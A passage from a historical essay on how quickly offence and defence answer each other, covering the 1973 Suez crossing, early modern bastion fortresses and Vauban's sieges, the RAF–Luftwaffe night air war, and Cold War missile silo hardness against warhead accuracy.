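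Israeli tactics helped the Egyptians. In 1967 Israeli tanks had beaten infantry more or less unaided, and in 1973 their crews charged again with little infantry or artillery support. Within days the crews learned to post a lookout for missiles and to fire at the launch point, so that the man steering the missile lost control of it. They also went back to taking infantry with them.

The anti-aircraft missiles mainly made Israeli pilots release their bombs from further away, so they often missed. The air force lost thirty planes on both fronts in the first 27 hours, which alarmed its commanders, but the CIA calculates that the loss rate for the war was lower than in 1967. The Egyptians also faced fewer air attacks because the Israelis soon sent most of their aircraft to the Golan Heights, where the Syrians were much closer to Israel itself. When planes did hit a bridge, the Egyptians could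 replace the broken section in about an hour.

The shortage of men in the strongpoints probably made little difference, because another 340 infantry could not have stopped a first wave of 8,000. The missing tanks mattered more, because they could have fired on the boats from the rampart. But the forward brigade had only 110 tanks for a canal 175 kilometres long, or one for every 1.6 kilometres. The Egyptians crossed along the whole front without a main attack, and Gonen's headquarters lost hours looking for one.

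Surprise mattered most, because it made all the other measures more effective. With two days' notice, the Israelis would have had tanks on the rampart and reserve divisions close behind, and their aircraft would already have attacked the missile sites. The Egyptians might still have crossed, but with losses closer to what they had feared.

### A defence line or a warning line?

Israeli officers disagreed about what the strongpoints were for. Some saw them as a warning line, where a few men would watch the canal and raise the alarm while tanks did the fighting. Others wanted them to stop the Egyptians at the water. The general staff's war plans treated the line as a *kav atzira*, or "stop line", that the army had to hold at all costs. But after the fighting along the canal ended in 1970, the army closed about a quarter of the strongpoints, and by October 1973 it had men in just sixteen, staffing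 the line as if it were meant only to give warning.

This confusion did serious harm once the attack began. The garrison of a warning line should leave once it has given the warning, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, kept telling Gonen until mid-morning the next day to evacuate only the posts that were not near a major enemy thrust. By then the Egyptians had surrounded nearly all of them. The men inside radioed for help, and tank crews who had been taught never to abandon their comrades drove to the rescue and into Egyptian ambushes. Gawrych attributes most of Israel's heavy losses in the first two days to these attempts, so the Israelis would have been better off that night if the forts had been empty.

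The CIA points out that the Bar-Lev Line's position on the canal bank also deprived the Israelis of advance warning, since the Egyptian army could assemble just across the water and attack at once. If the Israelis had kept their main defences further back in the desert, they could have watched the Egyptians coming.

### The Israelis cross the other way

The Egyptians were now relying on a static defence of their own. The older missiles in their anti-aircraft system took about nine hours to move, and Egyptian troops in Sinai were safe from air attack only within the system's range. On 14 October Sadat sent his armour beyond that range to take pressure off Syria, over the protests of his chief of staff. The Egyptians lost some 250 tanks that day. Many of these had come from the reserves on the western bank, leaving far fewer troops there to meet an attack.

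Israeli scouts had found an undefended gap between the two Egyptian armies, just north of the Great Bitter Lake. *Crossing under Fire* (Jennings, 2023) follows Ariel Sharon's division through it on the night of 15 October. Paratroopers crossed the canal in rubber boats in the small hours and met no resistance. On the roads behind them, one brigade had 70 of its 97 tanks destroyed or damaged while trying to clear the way past an old agricultural station known as the Chinese Farm. A 400-ton rolling bridge that the Israelis had built for such a crossing broke down on the way to the canal.

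Rafts carried twenty Israeli tanks across the canal on the morning of the 16th. That afternoon the tanks attacked the nearest missile and radar sites and began to open a hole in the air defences for Israeli aircraft. The missiles had given the air force trouble for ten days, but they were no use against tanks coming from behind.

The Israelis followed with much larger forces and turned south towards the city of Suez and the Third Army's supply road from Cairo. Abouseada insists that the Egyptians had these troops surrounded and could have destroyed them. Jennings credits the crossing with ending the war on terms favourable to Israel. But Sadat had wanted to restart negotiations, and Egypt later recovered the whole of Sinai by treaty.

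### The time they were counting on

The Egyptians had years to study a fixed obstacle at the Suez Canal, so they could measure the sand, test different pumps and buy the right number. There is less evidence of how the Germans studied Eben-Emael, but they chose pilots who could land on its small roof and explosives suited to its thick armour. Neither the roof nor the armour was likely to change before they arrived.

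In both cases, the defenders guessed how the enemy would attack and scheduled their own troop movements around that guess. The Belgians thought they had days because siege guns need days to wreck a fort. French and British divisions were to use that time to reach their positions, just as Israeli reservists were to reach the canal while the Egyptians struggled to get through the sand rampart. Thicker concrete or a higher rampart would have helped little. The defenders would have done better to ask what the reserves should do if the enemy got through on the first day.

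But preparing for an attack would have been very expensive, as it had been in May 1973, when the Israelis saw similar Arab preparations and called up some of their reserves, although Ze'ira thought war very unlikely. No attack came. When he again said that autumn that war was very unlikely, few senior commanders questioned him.

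## Has fortification ever regained the advantage after being defeated?

Fortification recovered in early modern Europe, but it took about a century and meant building new fortresses. Around 1430 improved guns began to knock down castles that had once held out for months. By the 1530s architects had developed a fortress that could withstand those guns, and its descendants remained useful until the 1860s. A determined army could still usually take one of these fortresses if it had enough time. The garrisons at Eben-Emael and on the Suez Canal had no chance to try a better design.

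### How guns beat tall walls

Medieval builders made walls tall to keep out men with ladders. The walls could be thin, because catapults seldom brought a strong wall down. In the early fourteenth century the French writer Pierre Dubois complained that an army could hardly take a castle within a year, and that the conquest cost more than it was worth.

For a hundred years cannon made little difference to how towns were taken. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, describes how English guns at Berwick in 1333 wrecked houses and churches, but the town surrendered only when its food ran out. At Rouen in 1418 the English had many bombards, heavy guns that threw stone balls, but still needed nearly six months to starve the town into surrender.

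Guns improved in several ways between about 1400 and 1430. Smiths learned to build barrels from long iron staves bound with hoops, like a cask. The barrel of a large gun had been about 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide, and it grew to three times or more. In a longer barrel, the burning powder pushed the ball for longer, so the ball flew faster. A ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a ball flying 50% faster hits with more than twice the energy.

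Crews could also fire more often, because they no longer had to seal the ball in with wet mud and wait for it to dry. When crews still used mud, one gunner fired three times in a day, and people thought he must be in league with the devil, so he had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome. Powder makers began to mix their powder wet and dry it into grains, which burned faster, and some gunners thought this made it three times as strong. Cannon also became about a third cheaper.

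A tall, thin wall was an easy target for such guns. Once they had broken the lower part, the weight above helped bring the rest down. Harfleur, which had resisted the English for over three months in 1440, surrendered to the French after seventeen days of bombardment in 1449. The English guns in 1440 were fairly weak, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but the French took many other places just as fast. A contemporary English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French captured in 1450 alone.

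Guns were already a known method of attack, and castle owners had watched them grow for a century as they improved. Yet in about 1420 a German author still argued that a well-equipped castle with good gunners could hold off any enemy until help came. Most of the sieges he could have known about supported his view.

### A wall with no blind spots

The new fortress was called the *trace italienne*, or Italian outline. The simplest version was a square with a *bastion*, a solid, arrowhead-shaped gun platform, pointing outwards from each corner. The bastion's two long sides, called faces, met at the point, and its two short sides, called flanks, joined it to the straight main wall.

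Men at the top of an old castle's round tower could not easily hit an enemy crouching at its foot. The curve of the tower also hid him from the neighboring towers, so he could dig under the wall in some safety. Architects solved this by lining up each face of a bastion with the flank of the next one. Guns in that flank could fire along the whole face and along the main wall, so they could hit an attacker anywhere at the foot of either.

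The wall was low and very thick, with earth packed behind brick or stone. Cannonballs that would have shattered a free-standing wall buried themselves in the earth. The builders dug a wide ditch to keep ladders out, which left much of the wall below ground level. The *covered way*, a path where infantry could shoot from behind a bank, ran along the ditch's outer edge. A bare slope, the *glacis*, ran gently down from the top of this bank towards the open country.

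The slope hid most of the wall from distant guns. To hit the wall low, a besieger had to drag his guns up to the ditch, under fire all the way. He often also had to capture triangular outworks in front of the main wall.

Bastions first appeared in Italy around 1450, and Italian architects had perfected the system by the 1520s, according to Parker's *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976). An army could no longer expect to take a town with these defences by battering a hole in the wall and charging through. It had to surround the town and starve it.

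| Siege | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Rouen, 1418–19 | nearly 6 months | starved out |
| Guise, 1424–25 | about a year | ran short of supplies |
| Harfleur, 1449 | 17 days | surrendered after bombardment |
| Bayeux, 1450 | 16 days | guns brought down almost the whole wall |
| Blaye, 1451 | 5 days | guns broke the walls in many places |
| Geertruidenberg, 1593 | 89 days | surrendered |
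| Maastricht, 1632 | 74 days | surrendered |
| Maastricht, 1673 | 17 days | surrendered to Vauban's new method |
| Maastricht, 1676 | 52 days | besiegers gave up |
| Lille, 1708 | 117 days | surrendered |

The table is only a rough guide, because these are famous sieges and the armies varied a great deal in size and skill. Still, besiegers in 1600 generally had to plan for months again, whereas in 1450 they could often plan for weeks.

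### Starting again

Owners of old walls gained little from the new design unless they could afford to rebuild. They could heap earth behind a medieval wall or lower its towers to carry guns, but a round tower still had a blind spot in front of it. Bastions, a wide ditch and a clear slope also needed a broad belt of land outside the town, where people had often built houses. In 1548 the French military writer Fourquevaux said that fortifications more than thirty years old hardly deserved the name. Parker adds that medieval castles kept their value where an enemy could not easily bring up artillery.

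Rebuilding was slow and very expensive. The new citadel at Lille alone took about 60 million bricks, and it was one part of the double belt of fortresses that France built along its northern border between 1668 and 1698.

Many rulers whose castles fell to guns lost their territory before they could build anything better, and architects learned what to build from other people's defeats. The English lost Normandy in 1450. The Moorish kingdom of Granada had held out for centuries, but Ferdinand and Isabella conquered its strongholds between 1482 and 1492 with about 180 siege guns. The French took their siege guns into Italy in 1494, and the Florentine historian Guicciardini wrote of the wars that followed that "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it".

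They also had decades in which to experiment, far longer than either side had in the air war of 1940 to 1945.

### Vauban's timetable

In the 1670s the French engineer Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban found a reliable way to take the new fortresses. He worked on at least 160 fortresses and directed more than forty sieges, according to a review of *Vauban under Siege*, a history of his methods.

Vauban first surrounded the town and chose the best point to attack. Then, according to EBSCO's account of his career, he dug three long trenches facing that point, each closer than the last and roughly parallel to the defences. He connected them with zigzag trenches, because a gunner on the wall could have fired straight down a trench that led directly towards him. The parallel trenches gave the besiegers somewhere to gather enough infantry to beat off a sudden attack by the garrison.

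Some of his guns fired with reduced charges, so that the ball just cleared the top of the wall and bounced along behind it, smashing guns and men. This worked especially well against bastions, because attackers could shoot along the same long, straight faces that defenders could sweep from one end. The last trench brought the besiegers to the foot of the slope. They took the covered way, placed their heavy guns at the edge of the ditch and broke open the wall. By then most governors were ready to negotiate a surrender.

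None of the techniques was entirely new. French engineers had dug covered approaches at Dax in 1451, and an account from 1416–17 describes something similar at Harfleur. Vauban combined them into a system. He is thought to have first used the parallels at Maastricht in 1673, and the town fell in seventeen days.

Vauban drew up a model timetable that allowed 48 days for a siege. A fortress's governor could use the same sort of calculation. Vauban's manual for defenders, *Traitté de la deffense des places*, covers how to estimate the length of a siege, and then the size of the garrison, its ammunition and its food. It also covers why governors defend their fortresses badly.

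Vauban's siege timetable was better at predicting whether a fortress would fall than when. *Vauban under siege* (Ostwald, 2007) compares his theories with a complete inventory of sieges from the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714). Landau, on the Rhine frontier, held out for 84 days in 1702 and 35 days the following year. Lille lasted more than twice as long as the model siege. Much of the variation depended on the garrison, the supplies and the besieging general, who could save lives by digging trenches up to the covered way or send his men to storm it, which might save several days.

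A siege could also fail if an army arrived in time to relieve the defenders. The Dutch abandoned their attempt to retake Maastricht in 1676 as a French relief force approached. Like the defenders of the Maginot Line and the Suez Canal, the garrison needed another force to use the time it gained.

### What France got for its bricks

The French fortresses faced their hardest test after July 1708, when the Duke of Marlborough and his allies badly beat the French army at Oudenarde. The French treasury was empty, and with no natural obstacle on the road to Paris, France relied on the fortresses of Vauban, who had died the year before. If Marlborough had marched past them, their garrisons could have cut off his supplies from behind.

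Marlborough besieged the French fortresses instead. The siege of Lille took up the rest of the 1708 campaign, until December. The allies took Tournai and Mons in 1709, four more fortresses in 1710 and Bouchain in 1711. They had won nearly every siege, but they had lost many men and were still in northern France. By the end of 1711 Marlborough had lost his political support in London, and Queen Anne dismissed him. The French recovered in 1712 and made peace the next year on fairly good terms.

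The fortresses kept France in the war until its enemies began to tire of it. HistoryNet goes further and concludes that they saved France from ruin in those years. That gives them a little too much credit, since British politics helped to remove Marlborough and the French still had an army in the field. But if Marlborough had been able to reach Paris in 1709, events in London in 1711 would have mattered much less.

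### Did the fortress create the modern army?

Historians have also argued about whether these fortresses changed European states as well as European wars. In a 1955 lecture, Michael Roberts proposed that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. He thought it began with tactics, when Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander, and later King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden replaced huge squares of pikemen with smaller units in lines, which fired volleys. This took so much drill that it no longer made sense to send the men home after each campaign. With trained, permanent armies, generals could attempt larger operations, which required still more men. Governments had to tax and organise their subjects to pay for these armies.

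Parker agreed that armies had grown enormously but thought Roberts was wrong about the cause. The emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and Spain's army in the Netherlands reached 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six. Parker argued that the first big increase, in the 1530s, happened because it took so many men to surround a town with bastions and starve it out. In a 1988 book, he also used the military revolution to help explain how Europeans came to control more than a third of the world by 1800.

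John Lynn tested the argument on French sieges in a 1991 article. He found that besieging armies had not grown much over the period, although France needed more and more men for its garrisons. He put more weight on the state's growing wealth and population. In a later essay, *Forging the Western army in seventeenth-century France* (2015), he credits the Dutch and Swedes with the early advances and the French with leading the changes after about 1650.

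Parker's own figures partly support Lynn on timing. The French army had about 40,000 men in the 1470s and only 50,000 in the 1550s, by which time the new fortresses had spread through northern Italy and the Low Countries. It reached 150,000 in the 1630s and 400,000 in the 1700s. If bastions were the main reason armies grew, their effect on the French army took decades to appear.

Garrisons tied up many soldiers. Gustavus Adolphus commanded 183,000 men in 1631, and the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution* puts 62,000 of them in 98 garrisons, another 66,000 at sieges and just 20,000 in his main field army. This is weaker evidence for Parker than it looks, because most of those men were in Germany, which Parker lists among the regions where the new fortresses were largely absent. Gustavus needed garrisons to hold the country whatever kind of walls it had.

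Jeremy Black argues that stronger states made larger armies possible, reversing Parker's order of events. They disagree less than this suggests, because Parker had said in 1976 that no government could use such large armies until it could pay, feed and move them. Black also dates much of the important change to after 1660. The volume he edited, *Global Military Transformations 1450-1800*, has separate studies of Spain, Portugal, Germany, Italy, the British Isles and war at sea, and several of its contributors want to move beyond the idea of a single revolution.

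The theory is weakest outside Europe. The Ottomans raised very large armies without building many Italian-style fortresses. Many Chinese cities had massive walls with packed-earth cores long before Europeans arrived with siege guns, so builders there had much less reason to adopt a new design.

Lynn and Black make the stronger case about armies. The fortress made war slower and more expensive, but a ruler could respond only if he had the money. Rogers gives a more useful account of the contest between guns and walls than Roberts or Parker does. He describes several revolutions, each partly an attempt to correct an imbalance left by the one before, with long quiet periods in between. Cannon gave attackers the advantage over castles, and the bastion restored it to defenders. Vauban's trenches then returned part of it to attackers, though a strong fortress such as Lille could still hold out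 for months.

By the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, attackers had rifled guns, which were far more accurate and fired much farther. Even so, Vauban's old defences at Belfort, Verdun and Péronne held out longer than expected.

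## How quickly did attack and defence answer each other in the air war of 1940 to 1945?

In the night air war over Germany, most new methods worked for less than a year and a half before the other side countered them, and some for only a few weeks. Tactics changed fastest, because crews could fly the same aircraft differently the next night, whereas a new radar set took months to design and fit.

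The RAF turned to night bombing in April 1940, after losing up to half the aircraft on some daylight raids. Darkness hid the bombers but made targets so hard to find that by the end of 1941 the RAF had given up trying to hit anything smaller than a city.

The share of bombers that failed to return is the simplest measure of which side was ahead. The RAF officer O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, cites RAF studies that treated a loss rate of 5 per cent over three months as unacceptable and 7 per cent as ruinous. A crew that flew thirty raids had about one chance in five of surviving them all at a 5 per cent loss rate, and a slightly better than even chance at 2 per cent.

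### The Kammhuber Line

Colonel Josef Kammhuber took charge of the German night fighters in July 1940. His crews had no radar in their aircraft, so he placed a belt of searchlights behind the coast to light up the bombers. The bombers often crossed the belt before a fighter could attack. During 1941, as Back to Normandy describes, he added a chain of radar "boxes", areas of sky where a controller on the ground could guide a fighter to a bomber. The British named the whole system the Kammhuber Line.

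A box was about 20 miles wide. A long-range radar, the Freya, gave the first warning but could not measure height. Two shorter-range Würzburg radars then took over, one following a bomber and the other the German fighter. Plotters projected the two positions onto a screen as coloured dots, and the controller radioed directions until the fighter was slightly below the bomber and about a mile behind. From 1942 many fighters also carried a small radar, the Lichtenstein, for the last part of the chase. A pilot who reached the edge of his box had to let the bomber go and return to his beacon.

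The British worked this out from radio signals, air reconnaissance and a Würzburg radar that commandos captured on the French coast in February 1942. By May they knew the boundaries of the boxes and that each controller handled only one interception at a time, according to *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the Canadian air force's official history.

Kammhuber wanted to cover all of Germany with boxes. That same month he asked for 600 more Würzburg radars and 150,000 more ground staff, but his superiors, busy with the war in Russia, refused.

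### Why the bomber stream got through

Suppose an interception takes ten minutes. A box can then manage six an hour, however many bombers fly through it. If 1,000 bombers cross a chain of eight boxes in an hour and a half, the controllers can attempt at most

8 boxes × 9 interceptions = 72,

or one for every 14 bombers. If the same bombers take seven hours, the limit rises to 8 × 42 = 336, or one for every three. If they also spread out over 24 boxes, it rises to 1,008, and the Germans could in principle attack every one of them.

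Ten minutes is only an illustration, and some boxes had a second fighter that could begin another attack. But British raids before 1942 looked much like the last case. They could last more than seven hours, and each crew found its own way. In March 1942 the RAF began to use Gee, a radio navigation aid accurate enough to keep hundreds of crews on one route at set times. This let them fly in a *bomber stream*, a dense column that passed quickly through only a few boxes.

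Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, first tried the stream on a large scale against Cologne on 30 May 1942. He sent 1,047 aircraft and planned a 90-minute attack, though O'Dell puts it at 150 minutes. The stream passed through eight boxes. The Germans made just 25 controlled interceptions, while hundreds of their airmen waited for bombers that never came near.

The RAF lost 41 aircraft, or 3.9 per cent. This was slightly more than on earlier raids on Cologne, but less than usual on a clear, moonlit night. Anti-aircraft guns caused most of the losses, but they could not keep up either. The first wave lost 4.8 per cent of its aircraft, the second 4.1 per cent, and the last, which was the most concentrated, 1.9 per cent.

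The advantage did not last. By August the Germans were jamming Gee over occupied Europe, and more of their fighters had the Lichtenstein. Bomber crews could still use Gee well enough to form a stream, but average losses rose from 3.7 per cent in the spring of 1942 to 4.5 per cent in the last five months of the year. In June 1943, when Bomber Command was attacking the industrial towns of the Ruhr, it lost 5.4 per cent on its major raids.

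### A secret that both sides kept

By then the British had a much stronger countermeasure ready, metal strips codenamed "Window". A strip reflects radar strongly if it is half as long as the radar's wavelength, so a bundle of strips falling through the air can produce an echo like an aircraft's. The Würzburg used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres and the Lichtenstein 61, close enough for strips about 27 centimetres long to confuse both.

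British scientists had known the principle for several years, but the RAF held the strips back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The RAF feared that the Germans would copy them and blind British radar in their next raids on England. German scientists had the same idea, which they called *Düppel*. According to a wartime timetable described in *Düppel considerations*, professors met on 19 January 1942 to discuss how to counter it. But test results that year so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, that he banned all further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the British heard about them. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* also attributes the delay on both sides to fear of imitation.

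The British used the delay better. They modified their own radars to reduce the effect of the strips, and in July 1943 Churchill approved the use of the strips. Göring's ban protected a secret the British already knew and left German radar unprepared.

It is harder to say whether the British should have waited so long. The strips would probably have saved many crews over the Ruhr that spring. But Bomber Command had only 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942 and 978 in July 1943, so a few weeks of surprise were worth much more to it in 1943. The fear of retaliation was exaggerated. When the Germans returned to bombing southern England in early 1944, they had about 524 bombers and lost 329 of them in four months.

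### Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips, producing radar echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. The British had switched off some of their usual radio jamming so that they could listen to the German controllers, one of whom told his pilots that the enemy were "reproducing themselves" and that he could not guide them. Radar-guided searchlights moved at random.

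The RAF lost about a dozen aircraft, 1.5 per cent of those it sent. It had lost 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. The British bombed the city three more times in the next ten days, losing 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent. Together with American daylight attacks, these raids killed as many as 41,000 people.

The British had used strips of a single length to disable the radar that guided German fighters, guns and searchlights, as well as the radar in the fighters themselves. This worked because the Germans had built all these sets around a narrow range of wavelengths.

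### Fighters outside the boxes

The losses crept up again so soon partly because a German officer, Major Hajo Herrmann, had already been testing a way to fight without radar. Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, wanted to send single-engined day fighters over the city under attack, where their pilots could see the bombers against the fires and searchlights. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* dates a trial of this method, *Wilde Sau* or "wild boar", to 3 July, three weeks before the British used Window.

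After Hamburg, the Germans sent crews from the boxes to hunt this way too. One of them shot down two bombers over Berlin in August. "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night," its radar operator recalled, though the crew still disliked fighting in a crowd. On 31 August the RAF sent 622 aircraft to Berlin and lost 47, or 7.6 per cent. The loss rate on the next raid was 6.3 per cent, and Harris left Berlin alone until the longer nights of winter, as the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* recounts. Wilde Sau also lost the Germans aircraft, because the single-engined fighters had no equipment for landing blind and a pilot who could not find a gap in the clouds had to bale out.

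The Germans then developed a second method for their twin-engined fighters, *Zahme Sau* or "tame boar". Controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the whole bomber stream was, instead of trying to pick out individual bombers. Pilots flew into the stream and looked for targets themselves. Window helped them because the cloud of strips showed the stream's route. O'Dell says the Germans first used this method in strength on 17 August, 24 days after the first Hamburg raid, against a raid on the rocket research station at Peenemünde in which the RAF lost 7 per cent of the bombers it sent.

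Every pilot now depended on one broadcast, so the British next tried to disrupt it. By the end of August bomber crews were using their combined transmitters to drown it out with engine noise. In October some Lancasters began to carry German-speaking operators who searched for the frequency in use and jammed it. Other German speakers, in England, gave the pilots false orders. The Germans turned to a forces' radio station, which played waltzes to send the fighters to Munich and jazz to send them to Berlin, until the British jammed that too.

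### The bombers give themselves away

By the end of 1943 many British bombers carried H2S, a radar that showed the navigator coastlines and towns. Many also had Monica, a small radar in the tail that beeped when another aircraft came up behind. Both sent out signals, and crews tended to leave H2S on for the whole flight.

The Germans recovered an H2S set from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. From November 1943 they fitted fighters with Naxos, a receiver that could detect H2S signals from up to 60 miles away. Another receiver, Flensburg, homed on Monica. Ground stations also tracked the bombers, once when the stream was only 40 miles from the English coast. By early 1944 most German night fighters also had a new radar, the SN-2, on a frequency that the existing strips did not affect.

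The British could have expected some of this. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* that in the autumn of 1942 the Germans were already using receivers to detect the radar of British aircraft hunting at sea, which gave the aircraft's targets time to escape.

RAF bomber losses over Germany averaged 4.1 per cent in November 1943 and 6.3 per cent in January 1944. On 19 February the RAF lost 78 of the 823 bombers it sent to Leipzig. On 30 March it lost 95 of the 795 it sent to Nuremberg, nearly 12 per cent and its heaviest loss of the war. By then Harris had withdrawn his Stirlings and older Halifaxes, about a third of his heavy bombers, from raids on Germany.

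The Nuremberg raid was an extreme case even for that winter. The sky was clear, the bombers left vapour trails, and the German controllers ignored a diversion near Heligoland. Four nights earlier, the RAF's diversions had worked and it had lost only 1.3 per cent of its bombers over Essen. Each side's equipment was practically the same on both nights, so much of the difference must have come from weather, routes and the controllers' guesses.

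### The British reply

In November 1943 the RAF formed 100 Group, which combined jamming aircraft with night fighters to hunt German night fighters. But the British did not learn of two German devices, the SN-2 and Flensburg, until 13 July 1944, when an inexperienced German crew got lost and landed in Suffolk in a Junkers 88 carrying both.

British technicians soon worked out the SN-2's frequency. The RAF already had longer strips, which it had used on D-Day to imitate invasion fleets on German coastal radar. These also worked against the SN-2, and bombers were dropping them within days. After Flensburg detected Monica from 130 miles away in a test, Harris had Monica removed from every bomber.

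From then on the Germans often could not tell where the main attack was. When one jamming aircraft missed a recall signal and flew to the Ruhr alone, the Germans took it for a force of fifty. Between August 1944 and January 1945, losses on the principal night raids were only 1.3 per cent.

### How long each answer took

The table also includes Oboe, which used radio signals from England to guide a bomber along an exact path and signal when to release the bombs. *The Combined Bomber Offensive*, part of the British official history, treats Oboe, H2S and coloured marker bombs as the basis of the great advance in night bombing in 1943.

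| New method | First used | Answer | First used | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freya warning radar (German) | by September 1939 | Airborne and offshore jamming | December 1942 | over 3 years |
| Radar boxes (German) | 1941 | Bomber stream | May 1942 | about a year |
| Lichtenstein radar (German) | February 1942 | Window | July 1943 | 17 months |
| Gee (British) | March 1942 | Jamming | by August 1942 | 5 months |
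| Oboe (British) | December 1942 | Effective jamming | January 1944 | 13 months |
| H2S (British) | January 1943 | Naxos receiver | November 1943 | 10 months |
| Window (British) | 24 July 1943 | Zahme Sau in strength | 17 August 1943 | 24 days |
| Window (British) | 24 July 1943 | SN-2 on most night fighters | early 1944 | about 6 months |
| Running commentary (German) | August 1943 | Massed radio jamming | late August 1943 | about 2 weeks |
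| Oboe jamming (German) | January 1944 | Oboe on new wavelengths | January 1944 | at once |
| SN-2 radar (German) | early 1944 | Longer strips | July 1944 | about 6 months |

Some of these dates are approximate, because new sets reached the squadrons over several months. The 17 months before Window include a period when the British had it but chose not to use it.

The two shortest German and British delays in responding in 1943 were for changes in procedure. Kammhuber's boxes had depended on keeping each fighter in its own area under one controller. The Germans dropped that rule and could use the same aircraft and crews over Berlin a few weeks later. Changing the radar in a fighter took about six months.

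The ground radars that directed the guns took even longer to recover. The Germans doubled their heavy anti-aircraft batteries, but the number of bombers these shot down barely rose in late 1943. The guns were still dangerous whenever the strips failed to cover the bombers. On 24 March 1944 strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers, and radar-directed guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

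The quickest answers were those someone had worked on in advance. The British expected the Germans to jam Oboe, so they had new wavelengths ready, and they kept the old signal going as a decoy for more than six months. The longer strips were ready in July 1944 because of D-Day. Herrmann had tried Wilde Sau before anyone in Germany urgently needed it. The SN-2 went unanswered for six months, and for most of that time the British did not know they had anything to answer.

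Neither side was consistently faster. The Germans adapted better in the second half of 1943 and the British from July 1944. But Harris had an advantage as the attacker, because he could call off raids when losses became too high and return when he was better prepared, while the Germans had to be ready every night. He called off raids over Berlin in September 1943 and for two weeks in February 1944.

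### Did electronics decide it?

O'Dell argues that electronic warfare did more than anything else to defeat the German night fighters. Some British officials doubted at the time that it could defeat them. In 1943 Air Vice-Marshal Bottomley of the Air Ministry warned that if the German fighter force kept growing, no amount of jamming would save the offensive, and he wanted Harris to bomb aircraft factories.

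Bomber Command's losses fell in 1944 partly because its targets changed. Between April and July, the share of its bombs that fell on Germany dropped from 40 to 8 per cent as it prepared for and supported the invasion of France. Crews made shorter flights and met fewer fighters, so losses would have fallen even without better jamming.

Germany was also running out of trained airmen. American escort fighters were wearing down its day fighters, and in February 1944 Germany lost 434 fighter pilots, about a sixth of the total. Most experienced night crews survived because they flew only in darkness, but fuel shortages cut the training of new ones. Meanwhile, the number of British bomber crews had almost doubled in the fifteen months to March 1944.

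O'Dell replies that the Germans could still do serious damage when jamming did not hinder them. In March 1945 they sent 200 night fighters after bombers returning to England and shot down 20 aircraft. Two weeks later, on a very clear night, they destroyed 8.7 per cent of a force of 277 Lancasters near Nuremberg. This shows that they had enough fuel for a large effort on some nights, but not necessarily on every night, and a force short of fuel might well save it for good weather.

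His best evidence is a series of eleven trial raids that the RAF flew in June 1945 against the German radar network in Denmark, which the Allied armies had left intact. The German operators who manned the stations never told a decoy from a real raid, and in the most elaborate trial they lost track of the bombers completely. Fuel shortages and lost territory can't explain these failures. But the RAF flew the trials by day and without German fighters, so they show how badly jamming confused the controllers, not how many bombers it saved.

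The strongest rival explanation is that the Germans lost their radar and listening stations in France and Belgium from the summer of 1944. On 4 November heavy cloud over France forced 749 bombers bound for Bochum, in the Ruhr, to take the old route over the North Sea. The Germans detected them while they were still assembling off the English coast and had time to get fighters into the bomber stream. The RAF lost 28 aircraft, or 3.7 per cent, according to the Government of Canada's *Armageddon over Germany*, compared with less than 2 per cent on a raid on nearby Düsseldorf at about the same time.

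This was only one raid, but it suggests that Germany's loss of the stations contributed a lot to the low British losses that autumn. Even so, the loss rate of 3.7 per cent was below the 5 per cent that the RAF considered unacceptable, so jamming might have been enough to keep the bombing going even if the Germans had still held France.

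## Could missile silos be hardened faster than warheads became accurate?

A missile silo stays where it was built for fifty years or more. From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union protected their long-range nuclear missiles with more and more concrete and steel, while each made its warheads more accurate against the other's silos. A silo had to become about eight times as hard each time the enemy's warheads became twice as accurate, and neither country came close to keeping up.

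### Hardness and accuracy

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, reaches another continent in about half an hour. The first American ones stood above ground in 1959, where a nuclear explosion miles away could have wrecked them, so in a crisis American leaders would have been tempted to fire them before losing them. A silo, a vertical concrete shaft with a heavy door, reduced this temptation by giving the missile inside a chance of surviving an attack. The US Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in silos in October 1962. By 1967 it had 1,000 of them, spaced miles apart so that one warhead could not destroy two.

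Engineers express a silo's hardness in pounds per square inch (psi), the highest air pressure above normal that the silo can take and still launch its missile. Most houses collapse at about 5 psi. At 1,000 psi, the blast presses on each square metre of the silo's door with a force of about 700 tonnes. This measure does not include other effects, such as how violently the ground shakes the missile. After the 1963 test ban, American engineers could not check their designs against a nuclear explosion in the open air.

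The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its *circular error probable*, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If the CEP is 500 metres, half would land within 500 metres of the silo.

### Eight times as hard

*Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the standard formula for the chance *P* that one warhead destroys its target:

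*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*LR*/*CEP*)²)

*LR* is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. If it equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough and *P* is 50 per cent. If it is twice the CEP, *P* is 94 per cent.

Close to a nuclear explosion, the peak pressure is proportional to the yield and falls roughly with the cube of the distance. The lethal radius therefore grows with the cube root of the yield *Y* and shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness *H*. For an explosion at ground level, a common approximation is

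*LR* = 5,370 × (*Y*/*H*)^(1/3) metres,

with *Y* in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and *H* in psi.

*P* depends only on the ratio of *LR* to *CEP*. If the attacker halves his CEP, the defender must halve the lethal radius to keep *P* the same, which requires making the silo 2³ = 8 times as hard. An attacker who cannot improve his accuracy likewise needs eight times the yield to double the lethal radius.

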